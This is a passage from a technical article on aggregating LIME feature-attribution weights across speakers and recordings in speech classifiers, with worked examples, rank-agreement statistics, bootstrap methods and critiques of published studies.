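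6. Analyse the full set of recordings with the chosen number, and use different masks for different recordings.

The formula in step 4 gives the number of copies at which a difference of $g$ between two weights equals two standard errors, assuming that the errors in the weights are independent. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 in the pilot and the analyst wants to separate weights that differ by 0.02, the formula gives 8,000 copies. Separating weights that differ by 0.01 would take 32,000. If that requires too much computation, the analyst can use larger units or report units with close weights as tied.

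Ten repeats are a reasonable default, and Visani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both used ten. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about 24 percent, compared with 35 percent for five runs and 16 percent for 20. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability measure for LIME changed little with the number of runs, although on one dataset five runs made the features look easier to tell apart than they were.

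The analyst can average the weights from the repeated runs. The average of ten runs of 1,000 copies is about as precise as one run of 10,000, as long as the penalty is small. A penalty of fixed size shrinks the weights more in each short run, and averaging does not undo that. With many recordings, running the repeats only on the pilot set keeps the amount of computation manageable.

The number of trained classifiers matters more than the number of pairs when estimating retraining agreement, because one unusual classifier affects every pair that includes it. The 36 pairs in Shen and colleagues' study come from nine trainings, so a single unusual version would affect eight of them. Five versions give ten pairs, four of which would be affected by one unusual version, so five is probably the minimum for a rough estimate. Running LIME at least twice on each version, with different masks, gives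 the repeat-run correlation for the same recordings. Comparing this with the agreement between versions shows how much of the disagreement comes from retraining.

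## Combining weights from many recordings and speakers

Even when repeat runs agree closely, LIME gives a separate list of weights for each recording. To rank features for the whole classifier, an analyst must combine those lists into one number per feature, and the choice of formula can change which feature comes first. In the formulas below, $w_{sj}$ is the weight of feature $j$ for speaker $s$, and each of the $S$ speakers has one explanation. The case of several recordings per speaker comes later.

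### Four speakers and three features

Take three features with these weights:

| Feature | Speaker 1 | Speaker 2 | Speaker 3 | Speaker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| B | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 |

The mean absolute weight drops the signs and averages the sizes:

$$M_j=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}|w_{sj}|$$

The combined weight is 0.30 for feature A, 0.25 for C and 0.20 for B, so C ranks second even though it has no effect for three of the four speakers.

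The signed mean keeps the direction of each effect:

$$\bar w_j=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}w_{sj}$$

Now C comes first with 0.25, B second with 0.20, and A last with exactly zero, because its positive and negative weights cancel.

Speaker 4's weights are also larger overall. Their sizes add up to 1.5, compared with 0.5 for each of the others. An analyst can give every speaker equal influence by dividing each size by that speaker's total:

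$$Q_j=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|w_{sj}|}{\sum_k|w_{sk}|}$$

The average shares are 0.50 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.17 for C. This gives the order A, B, C, the third different ranking from the same 12 weights.

Scaling makes sense if the totals differ for reasons unrelated to the features. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) point out that the size of a weight depends on the score LIME is approximating and on how many features share it. A recording scored at 0.95 usually has more score to divide among its features than one scored at 0.55.

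Scaling also enlarges noise. If a speaker's weights are all close to zero, dividing them by their total turns sampling error into shares as large as any other speaker's. It is sensible to check the totals before scaling and set aside speakers whose weights are no larger than the variation between repeat runs.

### When opposite signs cancel

A classifier that applies one rule to every speaker can produce the pattern that makes feature A look inconsistent. In the earlier example of a depression classifier, the score fell steadily as pitch range grew, and LIME's weights for the four ranges were +0.20, +0.07, −0.07 and −0.20. If a quarter of the speakers fall in each range, the signed mean is zero and the mean absolute weight is 0.13.

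Ranking by signed mean would therefore put pitch range last, although the classifier uses it for every speaker. Plotting each speaker's signed weight against their pitch range would reveal the rule, since the weights would fall as pitch range increases.

The sign of a feature's weight also depends on which class LIME explains. In a two-class classifier, the probabilities add up to 1, so a feature's weight for "healthy" is the negative of its weight for "depressed". If the analyst explains whichever class the classifier predicted, a cue for depression can have a positive weight for some speakers and a negative weight for others. Explaining the same class for every speaker avoids this.

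Dividing the size of the signed mean by the mean absolute weight measures how consistent the weights are in direction. The ratio is 1 if all the nonzero weights have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. Here it is 0 for A and 1 for B and C. The ratio doesn't show how many speakers a feature affects, since C scores 1 even though it affects only one speaker.

The median, the middle value when the weights are in order, limits the effect of that kind of outlier. With four speakers, it is the average of the two middle values, which is 0.20 for B and zero for A and C. B therefore ranks first, and would still do so if C's weight of 1.00 were 100. However, the median doesn't reflect a cue that matters for only a minority of speakers. If a depression classifier relies heavily on long pauses in a third of the patients and ignores pauses in the rest, the median weight is zero.

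### Noise that averaging doesn't remove

Taking absolute values before averaging causes a problem with noisy weights. Suppose the classifier ignores a feature completely, but sampling error scatters its weights around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute weight is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=0.10\times0.80=0.08$$

A feature with a weight of exactly 0.05 for every speaker has a mean absolute weight of 0.05, so it ranks below the noisy feature. Adding speakers doesn't fix this, because the noisy feature's mean absolute weight settles at 0.08 even as its signed mean shrinks towards zero.

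That comparison is a little unfair, because sampling error is usually similar for all the units in a recording. If the steady feature has the same noise, its mean absolute weight rises to 0.09, and it should rank slightly higher given enough speakers. With 50 speakers, though, the gap of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.013, so the order is still largely due to chance. The signed means differ by 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02, which is much easier to detect.

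The analyst can fix this by averaging each recording's signed weights over several LIME runs before taking absolute values. With ten runs per recording, each using different masks, the pure noise falls to about 0.025 and the steady feature to about 0.052.

With only two runs per speaker, the analyst can multiply the two weights and average the products:

$$P_j=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}w_{sj}^{(1)}\,w_{sj}^{(2)}$$

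The errors in the two runs are independent, so for a feature with no effect the products average out to zero. Feature A would still score 0.09, because its sign changes are real and occur in both runs. The product can therefore help distinguish sampling error from real differences between speakers, although detecting small effects requires many speakers.

### Features that appear in only some recordings

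Frequency bands and acoustic descriptors exist in every recording, but most words don't. LIME's own formula for overall importance comes from work on text, where this is the normal situation. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted features that help explain many inputs to score higher, and defined the importance of feature $j$ over $n$ inputs as

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_{ij}|}$$

SP-LIME, LIME's procedure for picking examples, measures a feature's importance as the square root of its summed absolute weights, then adds up the importance of all the features that the chosen examples cover. The square root matters in this total because it narrows the gap between very common features and the rest. It doesn't change a plain ranking of features, because it preserves the order of the sums. If every speaker contributes one explanation and absent features count as zero, ranking by mean absolute weight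 also gives the same order.

The formula is still in use. *L2GTX* (2026) applies it to clusters of patterns in time series. The scores grow with the size of the dataset (four times as many similar recordings would double them), so they are not comparable between datasets.

Summing favours common words. Suppose "the" occurs in 400 recorded commands with a weight of 0.02 each time, and "heat" occurs in ten with a weight of 0.50. The sums are 8 and 5, so "the" ranks higher, although removing it hardly changes any prediction. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest dividing by the number of explanations in which the feature has a nonzero weight, $n_j$:

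$$O_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_{ij}|$$

This gives 0.02 for "the" and 0.50 for "heat". But it assumes that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs, and a word that occurs only once can top the list if its weight is large. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences is a simple way to guard against this.

Their other proposal uses the spread of a feature's importance over the predicted classes. They calculate $I_j$ separately for each class, convert the results into shares $p_{cj}$ that add up to 1, and measure the spread by entropy:

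$$H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\ln p_{cj},\qquad I_j^{H}=\left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)I_j$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over all features. A word that matters for only one class keeps its full importance, while the word whose importance is spread most evenly across the classes gets zero. This works well for finding the words that distinguish the classes, but poorly for finding the frequency bands an emotion classifier uses overall, because a band that matters for all four emotions would drop to the bottom of the ranking.

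Van der Linden and colleagues compared the formulas on a two-class sentiment classifier, trained on part of a set of 3,000 sentences, and a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They removed words from each text in the order of each formula's overall ranking and recorded how far the predicted class's probability fell. Removing words in the order given by LIME's square-root sum lowered the probability only slightly more than removing them at random, and the first few removals lowered it no more than random ones. Both alternatives lowered it clearly more. Of the two, the average over occurrences had a slightly larger effect for sentiment, and the entropy version had a larger effect for the 20 topics.

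This is good evidence against ranking words by their summed weights. It has little bearing on rankings of acoustic descriptors, because every recording has a value for every descriptor, so no descriptor occurs more often than the others the way a common word like "the" does.

*NormLIME*, a method for combining LIME explanations, also averages only over the explanations that use a feature. Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, multiply each absolute weight by its share of that explanation's total:

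$$N_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,w_{ij}\neq0}\frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k|w_{ik}|}\,|w_{ij}|$$

A weight of 0.30 contributes 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 in an explanation that totals 0.50, but only 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 in one that totals 1.50. The formula counts a feature more when it makes up a larger share of an explanation. Despite the name, it does not give every speaker equal influence, because doubling all of a speaker's weights doubles that speaker's contributions.

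In the four-speaker example, NormLIME gives 0.67 for C, 0.15 for A and 0.07 for B. C ranks first because the average leaves out the three speakers for whom C had no effect. The average should include them, because a weight of zero for an acoustic descriptor means that the descriptor was present and made no difference. Leaving out recordings is reasonable when the features are words and the recordings don't contain the word being averaged.

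Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME on a classifier of handwritten digits by asking 83 people which of four images best marked the pixels that distinguish a digit. NormLIME received 939 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient-based methods a combined 283. The votes measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The version of LIME tested also used the square root of the summed squares, which is not the formula Ribeiro and colleagues published.

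Analysts can also use an overall ranking when computing individual explanations. Knab and colleagues describe a variant that runs LIME on every training example, combines the results using NormLIME and another average, and takes the combined results as a starting assumption for new explanations. This probably makes the weights steadier, but it also makes each speaker's explanation more like the group's, so separately computed explanations are better for checking whether speakers differ.

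### Counting how often a feature ranks high

Counting avoids the question of whether weights from different speakers are on the same scale. The top-$k$ count is the share of speakers for whom a feature is among the $k$ largest in size:

$$T_j=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\operatorname{rank}_s(j)\le k\bigr]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For the top two, the count is 100 percent for A, 75 percent for B and 25 percent for C. The count shows how widespread an effect is, but not its size or direction. With this cutoff, a feature that ranks third for everybody would score zero.

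The choice of $k$ is arbitrary, and how often a feature reaches the top $k$ by chance depends on the number of features. If rankings were random, each of eight frequency bands would be in the top three for 37.5 percent of speakers on average, compared with 3.4 percent for each of 88 descriptors.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) showed in *Summarize with Caution* that counts and averages can rank features differently. They used SHAP values, but the same summaries apply to LIME weights. In a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, capital gains had the third-highest mean absolute value, 0.73, but were among the top three features for only 20 percent of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34 percent.

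They also ranked features by range, the difference between the largest and smallest signed values. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. To find effects on larger groups, they used the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which ignores the most extreme cases.

Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. Seven of them later saw all four rankings side by side. Several looked for outliers by using features whose position changed between rankings, and one noticed patients with impossibly low blood pressure. As the researchers had hoped, the participants also became less sure of what the models had learned. Some worried about the extra time required.

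The table applies the summaries to the four speakers.

| Summary | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute weight | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | A, C, B |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | C, B, A |
| Median | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | B, then A and C tied |
| Average share | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | A, B, C |
| Square-root sum | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.00 | A, C, B |
| Average over occurrences | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 | C, A, B |
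| NormLIME | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.67 | C, A, B |
| Share of speakers with the feature in the top two | 100% | 75% | 25% | A, B, C |

For acoustic descriptors, the mean absolute weight is a reasonable main summary if the analyst also reports the signed mean and a top-$k$ count. In this example, those three numbers show that A changes direction, B is steady and C's weight comes from one speaker.

### Several recordings per speaker

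Speakers rarely contribute equal numbers of recordings. Suppose one speaker has 100 recordings and four others have 25 each. Pitch has a weight of 0.40 for the first speaker and 0.10 for the others, while speaking rate has a weight of 0.20 for everyone. Averaging over all 200 recordings gives pitch a weight of 0.25, so pitch ranks first. Averaging within each speaker and then across speakers gives pitch a weight of 0.16, so speaking rate ranks first.

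Fiorini, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neural networks reveal novel gene signatures in Parkinson disease from single-nuclei transcriptomes*, used the two-step average for a similar problem. They explained networks that classify single brain cells as diseased or healthy, and each person supplied thousands of cells. With recordings in place of cells, their formula is

$$F_j=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{r=1}^{n_s}|w_{srj}|\right)$$

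where $n_s$ is the number of recordings from speaker $s$ and $w_{srj}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in recording $r$. Each person then has one vote. This is the right choice for a claim about speakers, while the pooled average answers a question about a typical recording. A speaker with only two or three recordings gets a full vote with a noisy average, so a minimum number per speaker is useful.

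Fiorini and colleagues then multiplied each gene's average by a measure of how many cells expressed it, which raised the final ranking of widely expressed genes. They retrained networks on the top-ranked genes using data from all but one person and tested them on the person left out. The median accuracy was 0.833, compared with 0.632 for random genes. This result is inflated because the genes were chosen using data from the same people. Networks retrained on a third dataset, which was not used to choose the genes, averaged 0.868 with the chosen genes and 0.578 with random ones.

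The analyst can also average the signed weights within each speaker and take the absolute value afterwards:

$$G_j=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left|\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{r=1}^{n_s}w_{srj}\right|$$

Averaging each speaker's signed weights before taking absolute values removes much of the sampling noise. With 20 recordings per speaker and independent masks, a weight's standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.022, and a feature with no effect scores 0.018 instead of 0.08. This method also preserves differences in direction between speakers, so feature A would still score 0.30. But it cancels real differences between recordings of the same speaker. A frequency band may raise the score for "angry" in a speaker's angry recordings and lower it in the calm ones, so it is better to average the recordings for each emotion separately.

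Hjuler and colleagues kept emotions separate and showed the standard deviation over the ten utterances as error bars, which is more informative than a mean alone. But the bars combine differences between speakers with differences between utterances. Calculating the two separately would show which is larger.

The average weights also depend on which recordings are included. Hjuler and colleagues included only utterances that their models classified correctly, and Fiorini and colleagues included only correctly classified cells from people with Parkinson's disease. Such averages describe a classifier's correct decisions and can leave out the features behind its mistakes.

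### Published rankings of voice descriptors

A count and an average can give different results, as an early clinical example shows. In *Machine Learning Assessment of Spasmodic Dysphonia Based on Acoustical and Perceptual Parameters*, Calà, Frassineti and colleagues (2023) studied 28 women with a disorder in which spasms of the larynx interrupt the voice. They measured 48 acoustic descriptors of one Italian word and trained classifiers to reproduce experts' ratings of the voices. They then used LIME to explain each patient's result with ten descriptors.

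The researchers averaged each descriptor's weights, divided each average by the total for all descriptors, and called a descriptor relevant if its share exceeded 0.1. They described this threshold as arbitrary. It is also strict, because an equal share among 48 descriptors would be about 0.02. They don't say whether they took absolute values before averaging, which would matter for any descriptor whose weights varied in sign.

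For ratings of roughness, jitter was relevant in eight of the 28 predictions but had only 3.1 percent of the total weight. A measure of noise in the voice was relevant in a quarter of the predictions and had 2.4 percent. Both fell far below the threshold, so the final list does not show how often LIME picked them. Averaging jitter's weight over only the eight patients for whom LIME picked it would have made the average 3.5 times as large.

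The individual explanations also showed which features pushed the classifier towards errors. Jitter pushed some moderate cases towards "severe". For breathiness, the energy between 1 and 1.5 kHz passed the threshold, but Calà and colleagues recommended discarding it because it contributed to two of the four errors in which the classifier rated moderate cases as mild. Averaging a feature's weights over correct and incorrect predictions can't show whether the feature is useful or misleading.

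*A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* selected the 15 descriptors with the highest mean absolute LIME weight across training speakers. The study divided its interviews into a training set of about 216 speakers and a test set of 54, with one row of descriptors per speaker. It split the training set into five parts and explained the prediction for each speaker using a classifier trained on the other four parts. Because each speaker had one row, speakers who talked more did not count for more. However, the average mixes weights from five separately trained classifiers, so it is hard to tell differences between speakers from differences between classifiers.

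The study then retrained three kinds of classifier on five sets of 15 descriptors, each chosen in a different way. The table gives their average accuracy on the test speakers over ten random seeds. A classifier that always answered "not depressed" would be about 69 percent accurate.

| How the 15 descriptors were chosen | Random forest | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
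| At random | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| Statistical tests | 66% | 69% | 72% |
| Permutation importance | 67% | 64% | 68% |
| LIME | 65% | 71% | 82% |
| SHAP | 66% | 69% | 67% |

LIME's selection worked very well for the neural network, slightly helped the support vector machine, and did nothing for the random forest. The network's gap between 82 and 67 percent amounts to about eight of the 54 test speakers. The reported standard deviation of 2 points covers only variation between random seeds. The choice of test speakers adds far more uncertainty, and a 95 percent interval for 44 correct out of 54 runs from about 69 to 90 percent. The best of 15 results on the same test set is also probably somewhat inflated by luck. Even so, the network did significantly better than versions trained on shuffled labels, so it had probably learned something real about the voices.

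High accuracy is evidence that the 15 selected descriptors are useful as a group, but not that they are ranked correctly. Shuffling their ranks would leave the network with the same descriptors and essentially the same accuracy. The study reports the ranks without the average weights or their spread, so a reader cannot tell whether the top descriptor was clearly ahead or almost tied with others. It also did not test whether rankings were similar across individual speakers.

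In *Predicting competitive outcomes in professional e-sports from 60-second pre-match voice acoustics*, Kadri, Santos and colleagues (2026) averaged over a much smaller unit. They recorded a five-player team talking before 89 professional matches and trained five kinds of classifier to predict whether the team would win. The classifiers received 68 acoustic descriptors for each 50-millisecond frame, plus the difference between the two teams' official rankings. They predicted each match's result from the share of its frames classified as wins.

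For each classifier, the researchers used LIME to explain up to 100 frames in each of five test folds, or at most 500 of about 213,000 frames. They averaged the absolute weights over frames and then over folds. Neighbouring frames are very similar because they overlap by half, and 100 consecutive frames would cover only two and a half seconds of one match.

The study lists the ten highest-ranked features for each classifier. Counting the features that each pair of lists shares gives the following table.

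| | Decision tree | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Linear discriminant | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | – | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Random forest | 5 | – | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3 | 1 | – | 4 | 5 |
| Linear discriminant | 1 | 2 | 4 | – | 8 |
| Logistic regression | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | – |

The difference in team ranking came first on all five lists, so every pair of lists shares at least one feature. If the other nine places were filled at random, two lists would share about 2.2 features on average. The two linear classifiers share eight features and the two tree-based ones share five, but the decision tree and the linear discriminant share no acoustic descriptors. A claim that a particular voice descriptor predicts victory would therefore depend heavily on which classifier the analyst chose to explain.

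Kadri and colleagues acknowledge that LIME weights for correlated descriptors can be unstable or interchangeable, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also warn that averaging absolute weights can hide differences between matches, and between wins and losses.

All five players share one audio channel, and the researchers did not separate their voices, so it is impossible to calculate a ranking for each player from these recordings. All 89 matches also come from a single team.

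The ranking also comes from explanations of individual frames, while readers care about the prediction for a match, which depends on how many frames cross the threshold for a win. A descriptor that shifted the scores of many frames without moving any across that threshold would rank high but change no match predictions. Kadri and colleagues did not keep the signed weights for each frame, so they could not check the direction of any effect afterwards. They recommend that future studies save the individual explanations and apply LIME to the same unit as the classifier's final prediction.

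## Testing whether speakers share a ranking

Any formula for combining LIME weights across speakers will produce a ranking, even if the speakers' individual rankings have nothing in common. To find out whether speakers share a ranking, an analyst has to rank the features separately for each speaker and compare the results.

### One ranking for each speaker

The comparison is fair only if everything except the speaker stays the same. The analyst explains the same class for everyone, with the same units, fill and kernel width, then averages each feature's weights over a speaker's recordings and ranks the features by the size of those averages. The recordings should match too. If one person shouts in most recordings and another whispers, their rankings may differ only because of speaking style.

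Keeping the classifier the same for every speaker can be difficult because developers usually test it on people whose voices were not in the training data. When they have few speakers, they often leave out one person at a time and retrain, so each speaker gets a different classifier. The rankings can then differ because of the retraining alone. Shen and colleagues found low agreement between retrained versions in most conditions.

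*A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* used five classifiers to explain its training speakers, with about 43 speakers per classifier. One could compare feature rankings between speakers who share a classifier, then between speakers with different classifiers. A large gap between the two results would suggest that retraining affects the rankings. The study already had weights for every speaker, so this check would have needed no more LIME runs.

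The analyst also has to decide whether to rank features by absolute or signed weight. In the four-speaker table, speakers 1 and 2 have the same ranking by absolute weight: A, B, C. But A raises the score for speaker 1 and lowers it for speaker 2. If signed weights are ranked from highest to lowest, speaker 2's order becomes B, C, A, and the correlation between the two speakers falls from 1 to −0.5. Ranking by absolute weight suits a study of which features matter, but it drops the sign, so the share of speakers with a positive weight for each feature is also worth reporting.

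### Measuring the agreement

Spearman's correlation compares two speakers' rankings:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{d}\delta_j^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $\delta_j$ is the difference between the ranks of feature $j$ for the two speakers. Ranked by size, the features are in the order A, B, C for speakers 1, 2 and 3, and C, A, B for speaker 4. The three pairs among the first three speakers therefore have a correlation of 1. In each pair with speaker 4, the rank differences are 1, 1 and 2, so the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The average over all six pairs is 0.25.

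Telnoff and colleagues used the same average to compare repeated LIME runs. With speakers in place of runs, it is

$$\bar r=\frac{2}{S(S-1)}\sum_{s<t}\rho_{st}$$

where $S$ is the number of speakers and $\rho_{st}$ is the correlation between speakers $s$ and $t$.

Kendall's W measures the agreement of all the speakers at once. It adds up each feature's ranks and asks how far the totals are from equal:

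$$W=\frac{12\sum_{j}(R_j-\bar R)^2}{S^2(d^3-d)}$$

The rank totals $R_j$ in the example are 5 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C, and their average $\bar R$ is 8. The squared differences from 8 add up to 14, so W is 12 × 14 / (16 × 24) = 0.44. A W of 1 means all speakers have the same ranking.

When there are no tied ranks, W and the average correlation contain the same information:

$$W=\frac{1+(S-1)\bar r}{S}$$

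W is harder to interpret than the average correlation because it averages $1/S$ for random rankings, not zero. An average correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a W of 0.44 with four speakers but only 0.27 with 40. Comparing W between studies with different numbers of speakers can mislead, so the average correlation is the better main figure to report.

W can make agreement look stronger than it is. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five people judged about 90 written replies to a claim, and W was about 0.38 for persuasiveness and 0.24 for shareability. Five random rankings would give an average W of 0.20, and the observed values correspond to average correlations between pairs of judges of about 0.23 and 0.05.

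The study also shuffled each person's ranking 500 times to estimate chance agreement, and found agreement above that level in eight of nine conditions. Even weak agreement is easy to detect when there are 90 items to rank, but most agreement is hard to detect with only three features and four speakers. With so few, random rankings reach a W of 0.44 or more 27 percent of the time, so the four-speaker table is not evidence of agreement.

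Both statistics use only ranks and treat every feature alike. *BayLIME* (2020), which presents a Bayesian version of LIME, points out this limit for W and adds a measure that counts changes of rank more heavily for important features. This matters for speech because some frequency bands may have almost no effect for any speaker. If all speakers have the same four of eight bands in the top half of their rankings, but the order within each half is random, the average correlation is about 0.76, even though the speakers don't agree at all on which band comes first.

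Top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two speakers have in common, is a useful addition. Its chance level is $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of features. In the four-speaker table, the top-two overlap averages 75 percent, not far above the 67 percent that random rankings would average.

Rank correlation and top-feature overlap can both be high even when one feature's rank changes for most people. When Patel replaced people's exact ages with age groups, the median correlation between the old and new LIME rankings was at least 0.986, and the median overlap of the top one, three and five features was 100 percent. But in one version with three age groups, age moved by at least one place for 62 percent of people. An analyst who wants to say that pitch ranks first for most speakers should therefore count the speakers for whom it does.

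### How much of the disagreement is noise

Running LIME several times on each speaker's recordings shows how much of the disagreement between speakers' rankings comes from LIME's random masks. If the rankings from two runs on the same speaker correlate at only 0.6, rankings from two different speakers will rarely correlate more strongly, even if the classifier treats both speakers identically.

The runs need independent masks, because shared masks can make rankings look more similar than they are. In Patel's study, two runs that differed only in their random samples correlated at 0.944. When runs shared samples, the correlation was at least 0.986, even though the ages had changed.

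New masks reveal only part of the noise, because a speaker's ranking also depends on which recordings the analyst happens to have. To include this, the analyst can split each speaker's recordings into two halves and correlate the rankings from the halves. A half contains less data than the full set, so its ranking is noisier. The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, estimates how the correlation would rise with more data:

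$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between two single measurements and $R_k$ is the expected correlation between two averages of $k$ measurements each. For halves, $k$ is 2.

Suppose the average correlation between speakers is 0.25, repeat runs correlate at 0.95, and the two halves of each speaker's recordings correlate at 0.45. The formula puts the reliability of a full set of recordings at 0.90/1.45 = 0.62. Dividing 0.25 by 0.62, as in the correction for retrained classifiers, gives an agreement between speakers of about 0.40 with the noise removed. Dividing by the repeat-run figure of 0.95 would give 0.26, because it would not correct for most of the noise. The speakers' rankings still differ, though less than the raw correlation suggests.

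Splitting a speaker's recordings within one session can make their ranking look too consistent, because both halves have the same microphone, room and mood. Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, avoided this for 99 podcast speakers by putting whole episodes into one half or the other. They measured the pitch, energy and duration of individual words, without using LIME. The DAIC-WOZ depression interviews contain only one session per person, so splitting them can't show whether someone's ranking would last until another day.

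The same study shows how talkative speakers can skew results. Word duration had a split-half consistency of 0.79 when every word had equal weight, but 0.56 when every recording did. The other three measurements changed by at most 0.04. A speaker's LIME ranking could also depend on one long recording, and repeating the calculation with equal weight for each recording would reveal this.

### A stable average of speakers who disagree

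The Spearman-Brown formula also predicts how reproducible a group ranking is. Each speaker now counts as one measurement. With an average correlation of 0.25 and 40 speakers, the reliability is

$$R_{40}=\frac{40\times0.25}{1+39\times0.25}=0.93$$

If a second team ranked the features using 40 other speakers from the same population, the two group rankings would correlate at about 0.93, even though the rankings of any two speakers correlate at only 0.25. A high correlation between group rankings therefore doesn't prove that individual speakers agree.

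The group ranking is also a limited guide to a new person. Its expected correlation with one more speaker is

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}}$$

which can never exceed $\sqrt r$, however many speakers the group contains.

| Speakers in the group | Expected correlation with another group of the same size | Expected correlation with one new speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
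| 10 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

As speakers are added, the left-hand correlation approaches 1, but the right-hand one levels off at 0.50. Adding the last 60 speakers therefore barely helps a clinic learn what the classifier relies on for an individual patient.

These figures are approximate. The formula assumes that speakers are independent and that the analyst averages their ranks. A ranking by mean absolute weight can be less reliable, because a single speaker with a very large weight can change it, as happened with feature C in the four-speaker table.

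The reliability also doesn't show whether speakers fall into subgroups. If 30 speakers rank the features A, B, C and ten rank them C, A, B, the average correlation is 0.42 and the formula gives a reliability of 0.97. The group ranking is A, B, C, and new samples with the same mix would nearly always reproduce it, yet C comes first for a quarter of the speakers. A histogram of the pairwise correlations, which the analyst already has, would show the split as one spike at 1 and another at −0.5.

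Yeh and colleagues found a similar contrast at a finer level, between single words and speakers' averages over many words. In acted speech from nine people, differences between speakers accounted for 23 to 37 percent of the variation in a single word's pitch, pitch range or energy, after allowing for differences between words. The averages were almost perfectly repeatable, with a split-half consistency above 0.99, although differences in sex and recording equipment explain part of that. In two clinical collections, the averages were also highly repeatable, but no correlation with the severity of depression or post-traumatic stress exceeded about 0.15, which shows that a repeatable average can still be a poor measure of what a researcher wants to study.

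### Resampling speakers instead of recordings

An average correlation from 15 speakers would change with 15 others, and the bootstrap estimates by how much. The analyst draws speakers at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, recalculates the average correlation, and repeats this a few thousand times. The range containing the middle 95 percent of the results is a 95 percent confidence interval.

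Resampling has to draw whole speakers, with all their recordings. Suppose ten speakers have 40 recordings each, and a band's weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 between speakers and another 0.10 between one speaker's recordings. Resampling the 400 recordings individually would give the average weight a standard error of about 0.007. The correct figure is about 0.032, because the study contains only ten people. An interval based on recordings would be less than a quarter of the proper width, so a band could appear to rank clearly first when it might well rank third with another ten speakers.

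Kadri and colleagues followed this principle when they estimated the accuracy of their e-sports classifiers, resampling whole matches rather than single frames 2,000 times. They did not bootstrap their LIME rankings, which would have shown how often each feature kept its rank.

Resampling speakers with a bootstrap inflates $\bar r$, because a sample usually contains some speakers more than once and a speaker's ranking correlates perfectly with its own copy. The increase is $(1-\bar r)/S$ on average, so with ten speakers, a true value of 0.25 would come out at about 0.33. Leaving out the pairs that match a speaker with a copy removes the error.

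The bootstrap also works poorly with very few speakers. Yeh and colleagues warn that their intervals for nine speakers are biased downwards. For one measurement, the estimate was 0.160, near the top of its interval of 0.075 to 0.163. They were measuring a share of variance, so the bias could go in a different direction for a correlation between rankings.

With so few people, leaving out one speaker at a time is more informative. The average correlation in the four-speaker table is 1 when speaker 4 is left out, but 0 when any other speaker is left out instead. A result that depends this much on one person should not support a claim about speakers in general.

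### Emotion classifiers and three collections of recordings

Hjuler and colleagues ran the closest published test of LIME on speech, but they compared classifiers and datasets rather than speakers. Their method, EmoLIME, assigns a weight to each of eight equal frequency bands to explain how speech is classified into four emotions: anger, happiness, sadness and neutral.

The researchers used three collections of acted speech. EMODB contains 535 German recordings by ten speakers, RAVDESS has 24 professional actors speaking North American English, and IEMOCAP has ten actors performing scripts and improvisations in English. They trained six support vector classifiers, two for each collection, with one using a large standard set of acoustic descriptors (ComParE) and the other using wav2vec 2.0 embeddings.

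The explanations covered ten randomly selected utterances for each emotion in each collection. In the classifiers that used embeddings, the frequency bands below 3 kHz contributed most to predictions of anger and sadness. The highest bands had weights close to zero.

The researchers then used Cramér's test to check whether the weights came from the same distribution. The test compares two sets of points in several dimensions. Each utterance is one point, and its eight coordinates are the weights of its bands. The table gives the number of tests that detected no difference at the 5 percent level.

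| Comparison | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComParE against wav2vec 2.0, same collection | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 8 of 12 |
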